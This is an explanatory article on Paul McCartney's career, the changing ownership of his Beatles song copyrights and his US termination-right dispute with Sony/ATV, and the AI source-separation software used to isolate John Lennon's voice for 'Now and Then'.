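# Paul McCartney: his career, the ownership of his songs, and his views on AI and copyright

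## How did Paul McCartney's career in music develop?

Sir Paul McCartney (born 18 June 1942) is an English singer, songwriter and multi-instrumentalist. He became famous in the 1960s as one of the four Beatles, led the band Wings through the 1970s, and has worked mainly under his own name since 1980. He spent decades trying to win back rights to songs he wrote in his twenties. More recently, he has used artificial intelligence (AI) to finish a Beatles record and has campaigned against how AI companies use musicians' work.

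### Liverpool and the Beatles

McCartney grew up in Liverpool, partly on a council estate in Speke, at the southern edge of the city. His father, a cotton salesman, had led a jazz band in the 1920s and kept a piano in the front room. He suggested lessons, but McCartney preferred to learn by ear and never learned to read music. For his fourteenth birthday he got a trumpet, which he soon traded for a £15 acoustic guitar because he wanted to sing while he played. He is left-handed and struggled with the guitar until he saw on a concert poster that the singer Slim Whitman played left-handed too. McCartney reversed the order of the strings and wrote his first song on that guitar.

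McCartney met John Lennon on 6 July 1957 at a church fête in Woolton, where Lennon's group, the Quarrymen, played rock and roll and skiffle, a mixture of folk, blues and jazz. McCartney, who had just turned fifteen, impressed Lennon with Eddie Cochran's "Twenty Flight Rock", and the group soon asked him to join. His schoolfriend George Harrison joined in 1958. In August 1960 the band took the name the Beatles and went to play a residency in Hamburg. McCartney moved to bass guitar in 1961, when the band's first bassist left. Brian Epstein became their manager in January 1962, Ringo Starr took over the drums that August, and "Love Me Do" gave them their first hit in October. They became popular in Britain in 1963 and in the United States a year later. In 1965 the Queen made all four Members of the Order of the British Empire (MBE).

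Lennon and McCartney wrote most of the Beatles' songs. Both wrote words and music, unlike many famous songwriting pairs, which consist of a composer and a lyricist. They agreed to put both names on any song either of them wrote, and about 180 songs came out under the joint credit between 1962 and 1970. They often wrote the early hits together, but the credit also covers songs that one of them wrote alone, such as McCartney's "Yesterday".

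### "Yesterday" and the two copyrights in a record

According to his biographers, McCartney dreamed the whole melody of "Yesterday" in his room at the London home of his girlfriend Jane Asher's family. He hurried to a piano so he wouldn't forget it, then began to worry that he had heard it somewhere before. For about a month he asked people in the music business whether they knew the tune, which he compared to handing in something at a police station. Nobody claimed it. For months the song had placeholder lyrics about scrambled eggs, and he tinkered with it so much on the set of the film *Help!* that the director threatened to remove the piano.

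McCartney pieced the lyric together on a trip to Portugal in May 1965. He and Lennon each credited the other with the title. McCartney said in 1967 that Lennon had come up with the word, while Lennon recalled that McCartney woke one morning with the song and title complete. Lennon attributed "nearly all of it" to McCartney.

McCartney recorded "Yesterday" at EMI's Abbey Road studios on 14 June 1965, in two takes, with only an acoustic guitar. Three days later the producer, George Martin, added a string quartet. McCartney contributed some of the quartet's most distinctive touches, including a bluesy cello phrase and a long high note for the violin. No other Beatle plays on the track. Martin asked the band's manager, Brian Epstein, about issuing it under McCartney's own name, but Epstein refused to split up the Beatles. The band then vetoed a British single because the song was so unlike their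 other work. In the United States, where they had less say, it came out in September and spent four weeks at number one. The singer Matt Monro's version, the first of some 2,200 covers, reached the British top ten that autumn.

A record like this is covered by two separate copyrights. The *song copyright* covers the composition, meaning the music and words, whoever performs them. The *recording copyright* covers one particular performance, here the sounds that McCartney and four string players recorded in June 1965. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings*, recognises the composer and lyricist as the song's authors, and the performers or the record producer as the recording's. British law makes the same division, and the British Copyright Council adds that a song stays in copyright for 70 years after the death of its last surviving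 writer. For "Yesterday", the 70 years will therefore run from McCartney's death, since Lennon died in 1980.

The owners usually differ as well. SOCAN Magazine's *What's the difference?* explains to Canadian songwriters that a song typically belongs to its writers and their publishers, while a record company may own the recording. EMI owned the Beatles' recording of "Yesterday". Monro's version was a new recording with its own copyright. It earned nothing for the Beatles' recording, but it did earn money for the song, because every version uses the same tune and words.

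A *music publisher* is a company that owns or manages song copyrights. It licenses the songs to record companies, broadcasters and film-makers, collects the money and shares it with the writers. Lennon and McCartney's publisher, Northern Songs, held "Yesterday" and most of their other songs. A *catalogue* is a set of songs or recordings that one owner holds and trades together. Whoever buys a catalogue of songs gains the right to license every song in it and collect the money. Lennon and McCartney lost control of their catalogue in 1969.

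In Britain, two linked societies, PRS and MCPS, collect much of the money owed to songwriters. According to PRS for Music's *What is the difference between PRS and MCPS?*, PRS collects *performing royalties* when someone performs a song live, broadcasts it, streams it or plays it in public. MCPS collects *mechanical royalties* when someone copies the song, for instance onto a CD or an LP. Streaming and other online uses can involve both. CopyrightUser's *Public Performance, Royalties and Collecting Societies* says that a writer who has a publisher need not join MCPS. A third body, PPL, represents the people who made the recording. Film and advertising uses often need individual approval, which gives a song's owner some control over where it is used as well as an income.

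When a radio station plays Monro's "Yesterday", the song earns a performing royalty for the publisher and the two credited writers, and the recording earns a separate payment for Monro and his record company. If the song's share came to £100 and the publisher and the writers split it evenly, the publisher would keep £50 and McCartney and Lennon's estate would receive £25 each. Because the writers' share is divided according to the credit, Lennon's estate earns as much as McCartney from a song that Lennon did little to write. The song has been played often enough for these royalties to matter. BMI, an American society that collects performing royalties, counts more than seven million performances of "Yesterday" in the twentieth century.

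### Taking the lead, and going to court

McCartney began to overtake Lennon as the main musical force in the band during the *Rubber Soul* sessions of late 1965. The musicologist Ian MacDonald considered him the Beatles' "de facto musical director" from then on, increasingly dominant as songwriter, instrumentalist, arranger and producer. The band's recordings support this view. "Eleanor Rigby" (1966) consists of McCartney's voice, some backing vocals and eight string players, and he plays the guitar solo on Harrison's "Taxman", from the same album. After the group gave up touring in 1966, he pressed for a new project and invented the fictional band behind *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* (1967). He and Martin took turns conducting a forty-piece orchestra for its closing track, "A Day in the Life", although McCartney cannot read a score.

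After Epstein died in August 1967, McCartney gradually took over running the group too, with less success. He largely directed the television film *Magical Mystery Tour*, which brought the Beatles their first bad reviews. Norman Smith, their former recording engineer, remembered that Harrison "could do no right" in McCartney's eyes as early as *Rubber Soul*. Lennon said in 1970 that the band had gone round in circles under McCartney's leadership, though he was not a neutral witness by then. Still, the albums of those years include *Abbey Road* (1969), whose second side features a long medley that McCartney had proposed.

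Lennon left the Beatles privately in September 1969 and agreed to keep quiet during business negotiations. McCartney announced his own departure on 10 April 1970. By then he had fallen out with the other three over Allen Klein, the American manager they had chosen against his wishes. Leaving the band did not free him from Klein, because the four were still legal partners whose earnings were tied together. So on 31 December 1970 McCartney sued his bandmates to dissolve the partnership. In March 1971 the court gave him much of what he wanted by appointing a receiver, an independent person who takes charge of the finances during a dispute. The partnership legally ended on 9 January 1975. Lawsuits between the former Beatles, Klein and EMI continued on and off until 1989.

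### Wings, solo records and the return to touring

McCartney played every instrument on his first solo album, *McCartney* (1970), and his wife Linda sang some of the vocals. The couple made *Ram* together in 1971. He did not want to go on as a solo artist, and later that year the McCartneys formed Wings with the guitarist Denny Laine and the drummer Denny Seiwell.

McCartney deliberately started again from the bottom with Wings. In 1972 the band drove around Britain in a van and turned up unannounced at universities, beginning in Nottingham, where they played to about 700 people. They were paid in coins collected from the students. McCartney later admitted that he had dreaded rows of journalists deciding he was not as good as he used to be. The first Wings album, *Wild Life* (1971), had done poorly with critics and buyers. *Band on the Run* (1973), which he recorded with only Linda and Laine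 after two members quit, reached number one in Britain and America and stayed on the British chart for 124 weeks. Wings played no Beatles songs until the world tour of 1975–76, when they included five in a two-hour show. "Mull of Kintyre" (1977) became Britain's best-selling single up to that time. Wings broke up in April 1981, after Laine left in a disagreement over royalties and salaries.

McCartney's solo career since then has been uneven. Kerwick (2026), in *Paul McCartney*, a review for the British music magazine *DIY*, describes it as a series of peaks and troughs, with a strong album once or twice a decade, and blames the weaker ones on misplaced taste and trend-chasing rather than a shortage of ideas. Kerwick also says McCartney finds his direction on his own whenever a group ends, with *McCartney* and *Ram* after the Beatles and *McCartney II* (1980) after Wings. The Wings example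 doesn't quite fit, because he recorded *McCartney II* in the summer of 1979, before the band's last tour. But he does have a habit of recording alone, and he did so again for *McCartney III* during the 2020 lockdowns.

Between those records, McCartney worked on a wide range of projects. He had American number ones with Stevie Wonder ("Ebony and Ivory", 1982) and Michael Jackson ("Say Say Say", 1983), and he wrote and starred in a feature film, *Give My Regards to Broad Street* (1984), that critics disliked. He wrote songs with Elvis Costello, some of which appeared on *Flowers in the Dirt* (1989). With the composer Carl Davis he wrote the *Liverpool Oratorio* (1991), a choral work that received mostly poor reviews but topped the British classical chart. He also made electronic albums with the producer Youth as the Fireman.

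In September 1989 he began his first tour in ten years, and on 21 April 1990 he drew 184,000 people to the Maracanã stadium in Rio de Janeiro, at the time the largest paying stadium audience on record. Concerts have been central to his working life ever since. The Queen knighted him in 1997 for services to music. He put together his present band in 2002 and has now played with it for longer than he played live with the Beatles or Wings. In June 2022, a week after his eightieth birthday, he became the oldest solo performer to headline the Glastonbury Festival. In 2023 he and Starr released "Now and Then", the Beatles record he completed with the help of AI.

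### The Liverpool Institute for Performing Arts

McCartney also helped found a performing arts college in Liverpool. His old grammar school, the Liverpool Institute, which Harrison had also attended, closed in 1985, and McCartney wanted to find a use for the decaying building. George Martin introduced him to Mark Featherstone-Witty, who had set up the Brit School, a performing arts school in London, and wanted to open another. The project took them seven years and cost £20 million. The Queen opened the Liverpool Institute for Performing Arts (LIPA) on 7 June 1996.

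LIPA is a higher education institution that offers 20 full-time bachelor's degrees in performance and backstage work, foundation courses in acting and popular music, and one-year master's degrees in acting and in costume. In a 2017 survey of students who had graduated three years earlier, 91% were in work, and 83% of those worked in the performing arts. McCartney is LIPA's co-founder and lead patron. He does not run it, but over the years he has returned to attend graduations and go through students' songs with them. LIPA later opened a primary school and a sixth-form college, both of which were due to close in the summer of 2026.

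### The Boys of Dungeon Lane

McCartney released his latest album, *The Boys of Dungeon Lane*, on 29 May 2026, three weeks before he turned 84. Dungeon Lane is a road from Speke towards the River Mersey, where he went birdwatching as a boy. *Paul McCartney announces 18th solo album* (Mouriquand, 2026) reported that the songs draw on his Liverpool childhood and on his friendship with Harrison and Lennon before the Beatles became famous. In *Paul Announces New Album* (2026), a statement on his website, McCartney wondered whether he was only writing about the past, then asked, "how can you write about anything else?"

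According to the same statement, McCartney met the American producer Andrew Watt for tea in 2021 and, while fiddling with a guitar, hit on a chord he did not recognise. He changed one note, then another, until he had a sequence of three chords. Watt suggested they record it, and McCartney built the opening track on it, playing most of the instruments himself. They made the rest over five years, between legs of his tours, in Los Angeles and Sussex, with no deadline. One song, "Home to Us", grew out of a drum track by Starr. It is the first duet the two have recorded, according to Stereogum's *Paul McCartney Shares Four New Tracks, Bans Larry David From Shows* (2026).

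Counts of McCartney's solo albums vary depending on which albums are included. Official Charts' *Paul McCartney extends his lead as the most successful albums act* counts this album as his twentieth. That figure fits a list of all his pop and rock studio albums outside the Beatles and Wings, including *Ram*, the *Broad Street* soundtrack and a set of rock and roll covers first issued only in the Soviet Union. McCartney's announcement calls it the eighteenth "credited solely to Paul", which excludes *Ram*, co-credited to Linda, and evidently one other album. Adding the seven Wings albums to the count of twenty gives 27. None of these figures includes his classical works or the Fireman records.

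The album debuted at number one in Britain and number five in the United States. *The Boys of Dungeon Lane scores UK Number One Album* (2026), another statement on his website, describes it as his 24th British number-one album, the most of any act. Fifteen of the 24 are Beatles albums, including five released after McCartney announced his departure from the band, and only six are strictly solo records. Before *McCartney III* reached number one in 2020, he had gone 31 years without a solo number one.

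Most critics liked the album. It averaged 84 out of 100 across nineteen reviews on the review site Metacritic, and Kerwick gave it four stars out of five. Several reviewers thought the age in McCartney's voice suited the songs. But Jordan Bassett of *NME* thought the memories were less revealing than the album's publicity had promised, and Pat Carty of *Classic Rock* found too few memorable tunes. The album earned McCartney his first nomination for the Mercury Prize, the annual award for the best British or Irish album. On 7 October he released an expanded edition with three more songs from the sessions and a new mix of the duet with Starr.

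## Who has owned McCartney's songs, and what has he done about it?

McCartney signed away the copyrights in his Beatles songs in his twenties. Most of them went to Northern Songs, then to the television company ATV, then to Michael Jackson and finally to Sony. He kept earning money as a writer through all these sales, but he lost any share in the publisher's half of the income and the power to decide who could use the songs.

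### Northern Songs

EMI's publishing company, Ardmore & Beechwood, published "Love Me Do" and its B-side. George Martin thought the firm had done almost nothing to promote the single, so he sent Brian Epstein to the publisher Dick James. While Epstein was in his office, James made a phone call that got the Beatles a slot on national television. In February 1963 James offered Lennon and McCartney a stake in a company that would publish only their work, which few young writers had.

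According to Oxford University Press' *The Beatles and Northern Songs, 22 February 1963* (2013), Dick James Music held 51% of the voting shares in Northern Songs, Lennon and McCartney held 20% each, and Epstein's company NEMS held 9%. James also took a 10% fee before the company's income was divided, which left the two writers and Epstein with about 44% of it. When a song earned £100, the publisher received £50, of which James took £5 as his fee. McCartney's fifth of the remaining £45 was worth £9 before costs and tax, in addition to his £25 as a writer. The terms were good for the time, but James had the deciding vote. McCartney later said that he and Lennon signed whatever Epstein gave them without reading it.

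Northern Songs owned the songs. In August 1963, Lennon and McCartney agreed to write at least 18 songs over three years and assign the worldwide copyrights to the company in exchange for royalties. New contracts in February 1965 covered everything they would write for the next eight years. McCartney's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment* (2017) describes these agreements.

Also in February 1965, the owners floated Northern Songs on the London Stock Exchange. Lennon and McCartney were paying tax at 83%, while money from selling shares was tax-free. Each sold a quarter of his holding and made £94,270, according to The Beatles Bible's *Northern Songs is floated on the stock exchange* (1965). Buyers applied for all the shares on offer in less than a minute. The Press' *Scramble for Beatles Shares* (1965) put the number at 1.25 million, at 7s 9d (about 39p) each, while the Beatles Bible gives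 1.17 million. The difference of 80,000 matches the number of shares Harrison and Starr received between them. Published valuations of the company, £2.4 million and £2.7 million, are harder to explain, because five million shares at 7s 9d come to only £1.9 million. The flotation cut McCartney's stake from 20% to 15%, and outsiders could now buy shares in the company that held his songs.

McCartney may have given up part of his writer's income from the early hits in a smaller deal in 1966, although he is usually said to have kept all of his income as a writer. Since 1964, Northern Songs had paid his and Lennon's royalties to their company Lenmac. In April 1966 they sold Lenmac to Northern Songs for £146,000 each, The Press (1966) reported. The sale seems to have included future royalties on songs from before February 1965.

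### ATV's takeover

After Epstein died, Lennon and McCartney tried to get better terms from James and were rude to him when he came to see them. In March 1969 James and his partner, Charles Silver, sold their shares to ATV, which Lew Grade ran, without first offering them to the two writers. Lennon learned of the sale from a newspaper while on his honeymoon. Taraborrelli (1991) writes in *Going For a Song* that the Beatles were in India with the Maharishi at the time, but that trip was a year earlier.

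ATV then bid for the rest of the company, which it valued at about £9 million. Holders of 35% of the shares had accepted by early April, while Lennon and McCartney had a little over 25%, according to press cuttings collected by The Paul McCartney Project (1969). Each side needed a small block of shares held by a group of investors to reach a majority.

The Beatles' side was badly divided. Allen Klein, who represented Lennon, thought he could get better terms for the investors' shares, while McCartney's lawyer and brother-in-law, John Eastman, thought the plan was dangerous. Lennon also discovered that McCartney had been secretly buying extra shares, so their stakes were no longer equal. The Beatles Bible's *Beatles lose control of Northern Songs* (1969) describes him as furious. Lennon then insulted the investors by complaining about men in suits, and they sided with ATV. The Beatles Bible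 dates the loss of control to 19 September, and the *Daily Mirror* reported ATV's victory a week later.

Klein announced that the Beatles and their companies would sell all their shares, about 35% of the total, for £2 each, according to the *Mirror* report reproduced by The Paul McCartney Project. An attorney for the Beatles later called the price "nominal", but it was five times what investors had paid in 1965. Some accounts say Lennon and McCartney received £3.5 million for their own shares, but that sum matches the price of the whole 35%. McCartney's 751,000 shares would have come to about £1.5 million. In the £100 example, he still earned £25 as a writer after the sale, but no longer received any of the publisher's £50. He also had to keep writing for Northern Songs until 1973.

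### McCartney as a publisher

In 1969 McCartney set up his own company, McCartney Productions Ltd, now called MPL Communications. It looks after his work since the Beatles and has bought the rights to hundreds of songs by other people. They include Buddy Holly's songs and standards such as "Autumn Leaves", "Sentimental Journey" and "Stormy Weather". MPL is now one of the largest privately owned music publishers in the world.

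McCartney is to the writers of these songs what James and ATV were to him. He was proud of this business, and in the early 1980s he explained it to Michael Jackson, who was in England to record "Say Say Say" with him. After dinner one evening, he brought out a thick booklet listing the songs he owned. Jackson said he might buy McCartney's songs one day, and McCartney took it as a joke. Some versions of the story say McCartney earned $40 million a year from other people's songs, but Taraborrelli gives that figure for all of McCartney's record and song royalties.

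### Jackson's purchase

McCartney had already tried to buy his songs back. In 1981, when ATV's parent company was in financial trouble, he and Lennon's widow, Yoko Ono, offered £21 million for Northern Songs. Grade turned them down because other bidders wanted the whole of ATV Music. The Australian businessman Robert Holmes à Court took over the parent company in 1982 and put ATV Music up for sale in 1984.

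Jackson signed the deal on 10 August 1985. The price is usually given as $47.5 million. His executors gave a net cost of $41.5 million in MusicRow's *Sony to Acquire Michael Jackson's Share of Sony/ATV Estate for $750 Million* (2016). Both figures fall within the range of $40 million to $50 million reported that week in the Los Angeles Times' *Michael Jackson Pays $40 Million for ATV Music*. The newspaper's *Company Town* column later gave the price as $70 million and the year as 1984, but the other accounts don't support that price, and the negotiations began in 1984.

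Jackson bought about 40,000 songs, 251 of them by Lennon and McCartney. An executive at a rival publisher told the Los Angeles Times that about 80 of the Beatles songs were "real serious earners". The sale did not include "Penny Lane", because Holmes à Court had given it to his daughter.

Accounts differ on whether Jackson outbid McCartney. The Los Angeles Times named MPL among the losing bidders, and many later reports repeat this. But Holmes à Court's negotiator said that McCartney had first refusal and did not want the catalogue at the time, and one of McCartney's lawyers reportedly called it too expensive. MPL may have made an early offer and then dropped out. McCartney clearly had a chance to buy the songs, though only as part of a much larger catalogue.

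McCartney accepted that Jackson had bought the songs fairly, but his first complaint was about money. At a meeting in 1990 he told Jackson that he and Lennon had not known what publishing was when they signed, a point he returned to in 2025 when he spoke about young writers who do not own their songs. He wanted a higher royalty in recognition of what his songs had earned for the company, and he left believing that Jackson had agreed. According to Taraborrelli, when Eastman called Jackson's lawyer the next day, the lawyer said McCartney would get nothing extra without giving something in return.

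McCartney also objected to the use of Beatles songs in advertisements. ATV had allowed this before Jackson bought it, but Jackson did so more prominently. He licensed "Revolution" to Nike, with Ono's consent but not McCartney's, and "All You Need Is Love" to Panasonic for $240,000. McCartney told Jackson he was going too far, but had no veto. Ono, by contrast, called Jackson's ownership "a blessing" and thought that she and McCartney might have reached a stalemate if they had owned the songs together.

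### Sony

In November 1995 Jackson merged ATV with Sony's music publishing business to form Sony/ATV, which he and Sony owned equally. Sony paid him around £65 million, according to *Beatles song catalogue deal nets Jackson pounds 65m* (Lister, 1995). That is close to the $100 million estimated in *Company Town* shortly before the deal closed, although the Los Angeles Times' *Indebted Jackson to Sell Part of Music Catalog* later gave $115 million. Sony now earned money whenever a radio station played a Beatles record, even though its rival EMI owned the recordings.

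Jackson died in 2009, and Sony bought his estate's half of Sony/ATV in 2016. The two sides announced the deal in March and completed it on 30 September. Sony (2016) put the total at $750 million, including a lump sum of about $733 million. The Beatles songs were by then a small part of the sale, so the price is not directly comparable with the $47.5 million paid in 1985. Together with EMI Music Publishing, Sony/ATV owned or managed more than three million songs.

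### The US right to take a copyright back

By then McCartney had found another way to recover some of his rights, through American law. Under the US Copyright Act of 1909, a copyright lasted 28 years and could be renewed for another 28, for 56 years in all. Congress added 19 years in 1976 and another 20 in 1998, bringing the total to 95. Publishers who bought songs in the 1960s had bargained for 56 years at most. Congress did not want them to get the additional years for nothing, so it gave authors a *termination right*, which lets them cancel the original transfer and take their copyright back.

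The rules for songs transferred before 1978 are in section 304(c) of the U.S. Code's *Duration of copyright*. For "Love Me Do", they work like this:

1. The US copyright began on 5 October 1962. Adding 56 years gives 5 October 2018, the earliest date on which McCartney could take back his share.
2. From that date he had a five-year window. He could choose any day in it for the termination to take effect, and he chose the first.
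3. He had to give the publisher written notice between two and ten years ahead. The earliest possible date was therefore 5 October 2008, and his lawyers served the notice one day later.
4. He also had to record a copy at the US Copyright Office before the termination took effect. His lawyers did so on 15 October 2008.
5. On 5 October 2018 his share of the US copyright was due to return to him. It would last until 2057, another 39 years.

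An author can use this right even after promising not to. Without that rule, publishers could simply have made writers sign it away.

The right applies only in the United States, and for a song McCartney wrote with someone else, it covers only his own share. If "Love Me Do" earns $100 in America and the publisher and writers split it evenly, McCartney and Lennon's estate each get $25 as writers. Taking back his half of the copyright would bring McCartney another $25 from the publisher's share, and the remaining $25 would go to whoever held Lennon's half. An adaptation that a publisher has already authorised, such as a film that uses the song, can stay in use on the old terms.

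McCartney's lawyers repeated the process for his other songs as each came within ten years of its termination date. By October 2016, they had served notices with dates of 2021 for "Yesterday", 2024 for "Hey Jude" and 2026 for "Let It Be".

### The Duran Duran ruling and the case against Sony/ATV

Sony/ATV raised no objection to the notices for eight years. Then, on 2 December 2016, the English High Court ruled against the pop group Duran Duran, who had tried to take back their US copyrights from Gloucester Place Music, a Sony/ATV subsidiary. The group's songs dated from the 1980s and came under section 203, a similar rule for transfers made from 1978 onwards.

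Gloucester Place Music accepted that the band's notices were valid in American law. Fieldfisher's *Is there something I should know* explains that the company argued the band had signed contracts under English law that amounted to a promise not to use the right. The court agreed. Covington's *English High Court Issues Substantial Ruling Regarding Section 203 Termination* (2016) reports that the band would be in breach of contract if they went ahead.

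This was a serious problem for McCartney, whose contracts also dated from his time in England and assigned his songs for the whole world. He might recover his American rights but have to pay damages in England for doing so. According to McCartney's complaint, Sony/ATV executives encouraged this worry. The company's chairman, Martin Bandier, had been a rival bidder for ATV Music in 1985. After the ruling, he told Lee Eastman, one of McCartney's lawyers, that he had sent the decision to Eastman's father, John, "to show how the rights are exactly the same".

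McCartney's case was not quite the same as Duran Duran's. The English judge had assumed that Duran Duran knew in general terms about the American right when they signed. Congress did not create that right until 1976, so McCartney could not have known about it in the 1960s, and it is hard to see how he could have promised to give it up. His contracts also transferred the copyrights only as far as the law allowed. Still, neither point guaranteed that he would win in an English court.

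His lawyers asked Sony/ATV to confirm that the notices would not lead to a lawsuit. Bandier agreed that the notices were effective under US law, but the company would not rule out a claim for breach of contract. On 18 January 2017 McCartney sued in federal court in New York over more than 260 copyrights, including some of his early solo songs. He asked the court to declare that using his termination right would not break his contracts, and that the contracts had no force wherever they conflicted with that right. He did not ask for money apart from his legal costs.

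Sony/ATV called the suit "unnecessary and premature" in a statement quoted in Farber's *Paul McCartney Is Suing Sony to Get Back Some of His Best* (2017). In March its lawyer asked the judge to dismiss the case for the time being. Fortune's *Sony* (2017) reported his argument that Sony/ATV had never challenged the notices and that McCartney wanted an opinion on a hypothetical claim. The lawyer also said that English law governed the contracts, so McCartney should wait for Duran Duran's appeal.

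McCartney could not easily make plans for the songs while a lawsuit remained possible, even though nobody had yet sued him, as Sony/ATV correctly noted. His lawyer told the judge in April that Sony/ATV was using the threat as leverage, according to Law360's *McCartney v. Sony/ATV Music Publishing LLC et al*.

McCartney and Sony/ATV settled on 29 June 2017, before the judge had ruled on any of this. Fortune's *Paul McCartney Settles with Sony/ATV to Reclaim Beatles' Song Copyright* (2017) reported that the terms were confidential and that their effect on his claims was unclear. He may have taken back his American rights, or left them with Sony/ATV in return for better terms. The judge dismissed the case but agreed to revisit it if a dispute arose. Other British songwriters still had no American ruling on whether an English contract could stop them from reclaiming their American rights.

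### Campaigns before AI

McCartney also joined public campaigns to change copyright law. In December 2006 he was one of more than 4,000 musicians who signed an advertisement in the *Financial Times* asking for longer copyright on recordings. British protection then lasted 50 years, so the earliest Beatles records would lose it from the end of 2012. A review for the Treasury by Andrew Gowers had just recommended against an extension. Gowers argued that it would raise costs for the public and do little to encourage new music, since the recordings already existed. The musicians eventually got much of what they wanted when the European Union extended the term to 70 years in 2011. Britain applied the change in November 2013, too late for the original single of "Love Me Do", whose recording copyright had already expired there, though the song itself was still in copyright.

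In July 2018, before a vote on a new copyright directive, McCartney wrote to members of the European Parliament asking them to support a rule then known as Article 13. It would make sites such as YouTube more responsible for music their users uploaded. He argued that some of these sites profited from music without paying its creators fairly. Opponents, including Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, warned that sites would have to install automatic filters, which would block lawful material. The day after McCartney's letter, the Parliament voted 318 to 278 against moving ahead, but it approved a revised version in September. The directive became law in 2019. Britain, which was leaving the EU, chose not to adopt it.

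He next campaigned over how record companies share the money from streaming. In April 2021 he and more than 150 other artists wrote to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. When a British radio station plays a record, the performers, including session musicians, are entitled to a share of the payment whatever their contracts say. The artists wanted a similar rule for streaming, which they said would require changing only two words of the law. Record companies replied that such a rule would leave them less to invest in new artists. A parliamentary committee backed the musicians that July, but the government asked for more research instead of changing the law. In 2022 the competition regulator decided against a full investigation of the market, having found no sign that record companies were making sustained excess profits.

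## How did McCartney use AI on a Beatles record, and what did he say about it in 2023?

McCartney used AI to separate John Lennon's voice from the piano on an old home tape. This let him and Ringo Starr finish "Now and Then", a song Lennon had left incomplete, which they released as a Beatles record in November 2023. The software did not write or sing any of the song, but many people thought it had after McCartney mentioned AI in a radio interview that June.

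### Lennon's tape

Lennon recorded "Now and Then" on a cassette at his home in the Dakota Building in New York, singing at the piano with a television on in the background. Most accounts date the tape to 1977, but DW's *'New' Beatles track created with the help of AI* (2023) dates the song to 1978, and the American public broadcaster LPM (2023) dates the demo to 1979.

In 1994 Yoko Ono gave Lennon's former bandmates several of his demos. They worked with the producer Jeff Lynne to turn two of them, "Free as a Bird" and "Real Love", into singles for *The Beatles Anthology*, a documentary series with accompanying albums. They also worked on "Now and Then" in early 1995 but gave up. Lynne remembered spending one afternoon on it, while Harrison's widow, Olivia, said the work took several days.

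The voice and the piano were on the tape together, so the Beatles could not make one louder without the other. Studio engineers usually avoid this problem by recording them on separate tracks. Louder's *The Beatles launch 12-minute Now And Then film* quotes McCartney's complaint that whenever he wanted more of Lennon's voice, the piano "came through and clouded the picture". The tape also had a loud electrical hum. Harrison did not want to carry on, and McCartney said in 1997 that they had dropped the song because the Beatles were a democracy. But in 2012 he was still saying he would finish it one of these days.

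### The *Get Back* software

The film director Peter Jackson had a similar problem with *The Beatles: Get Back* (2021), his documentary series about the band's sessions in January 1969. The original film crew had recorded most of the sound in mono, with speech, singing and instruments on one track. New Zealand Film Commission's *The Beatles* describes how Jackson's sound team, led by Emile de la Rey, tried the best commercial restoration tools and found them inadequate. The team then recorded a set of high-quality speech, collected examples of music and noise, and trained its own software on them.

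Paris Smaragdis, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, helped with the software. Seidlitz (2022), in *Smaragdis Lends His Research Talents to the Benefit of Beatlemania*, reports that Smaragdis told the team it would have been impossible ten years earlier. He also found the film more demanding than academic work usually is, because the results had to sound good to experienced audio engineers as well as measure well. The team called the software MAL, for "machine assisted learning", after the Beatles' road manager Mal Evans and the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

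McCartney first used the results on his 2022 tour, when he sang "I've Got a Feeling" as a duet with Lennon's recorded voice, which Jackson's team had isolated from the Beatles' 1969 rooftop concert. MusicRadar's *Paul McCartney's Glastonbury 'duet' with John Lennon* describes the performance at Glastonbury. Giles Martin, George Martin's son, also used MAL to remix the 1966 album *Revolver*.

McCartney sent "Now and Then" to Jackson's team as well. According to The Paul McCartney Project's *Recording "Now And Then"*, they sent back three tracks: Lennon's voice, the piano, and everything else in the room. The sound was also clearer because Lennon's son Sean had supplied a digital copy of the original tape, whereas in 1995 the band had worked from a copy of a copy.

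### How source separation works

*Source separation* means using software to split a mixed recording into its parts. MAL is proprietary, so its exact design may differ from the standard method, which works like this:

1. The software cuts the recording into very short slices and measures how strong the sound is at each frequency, from low to high. The result is a grid, with time running along one side and frequency along the other.
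2. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, estimates what fraction of the sound in each cell comes from the voice. Its developers train it on mixtures whose separate parts they already have, so they can compare its estimates with the right answers.
3. The software multiplies each cell by its fraction. This keeps the network's estimate of the voice and removes the rest.
4. It turns the new grid back into sound.

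*MambaVoice* (2026), which presents a recent system for isolating singers, follows the same basic steps.

For example, a cell might cover a twentieth of a second near middle C while Lennon is singing and playing the piano. If the sound in it has a strength of 10 and the network estimates that 0.7 of it is voice, the voice track gets 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the piano track gets the other 3.

The network can get this wrong. If the voice accounted for only 5, the voice track contains 2 units of piano, which a listener might hear faintly. If the voice accounted for 9, the track is missing 2 units of Lennon's voice, and he may sound thin. *30+ Years of Source Separation Research* (Araki, Ito and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes interference, such as the leftover piano, from artifacts, which are new noises that the separation introduces.

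A simple fraction also fails when sound waves cancel each other. If the voice has a strength of 8 and the piano 5, but their waves are exactly out of step, the tape holds only 3, and no fraction of 3 can restore the 8. Araki and colleagues explain that newer systems therefore estimate the timing of the waves as well as their strength, or work on the sound wave directly.

In Michigan Public's *How producers used AI to finish The Beatles' 'last' song* (2023), Giles Martin described how he checked the results. He put the separated parts back together and compared them with a mirror image of the original, which he likened to getting back all the ingredients of a cake in their original amounts. If the parts add up to the original, the two cancel out and leave silence. This shows that nothing is missing overall, but somebody still has to listen to check that every sound is on the right track. In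 the example above, 5 and 5 would add up to 10 just as 7 and 3 do.

A voice-cloning system, by contrast, learns what a singer sounds like and then produces new singing, including words the singer never sang. Generative AI can go further and produce a whole new song after learning patterns from many existing ones. Jackson said his team had taught the computer what Lennon sounded like, so MAL's training had something in common with a cloning system's. But MAL needed Lennon's cassette to have something to separate, while a cloning system could have produced a Lennon vocal without it.

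The *Get Back* team also built tools that could restore muffled recordings and undo some distortion, which may mean estimating detail that the tape no longer holds. The credits for "Now and Then" list source separation but no restoration of that kind.

### Finishing the record

McCartney built a new recording around the isolated voice. He played bass, guitar, a piano part that matched Lennon's, and a slide guitar solo in Harrison's style. Starr recorded new drums, and he and McCartney sang on the chorus. Harrison's electric and acoustic guitars came from the abandoned 1995 session. Universal Music Canada's *The Last Beatles Song "Now And Then" To Be Released November 2* (2023) lists these parts.

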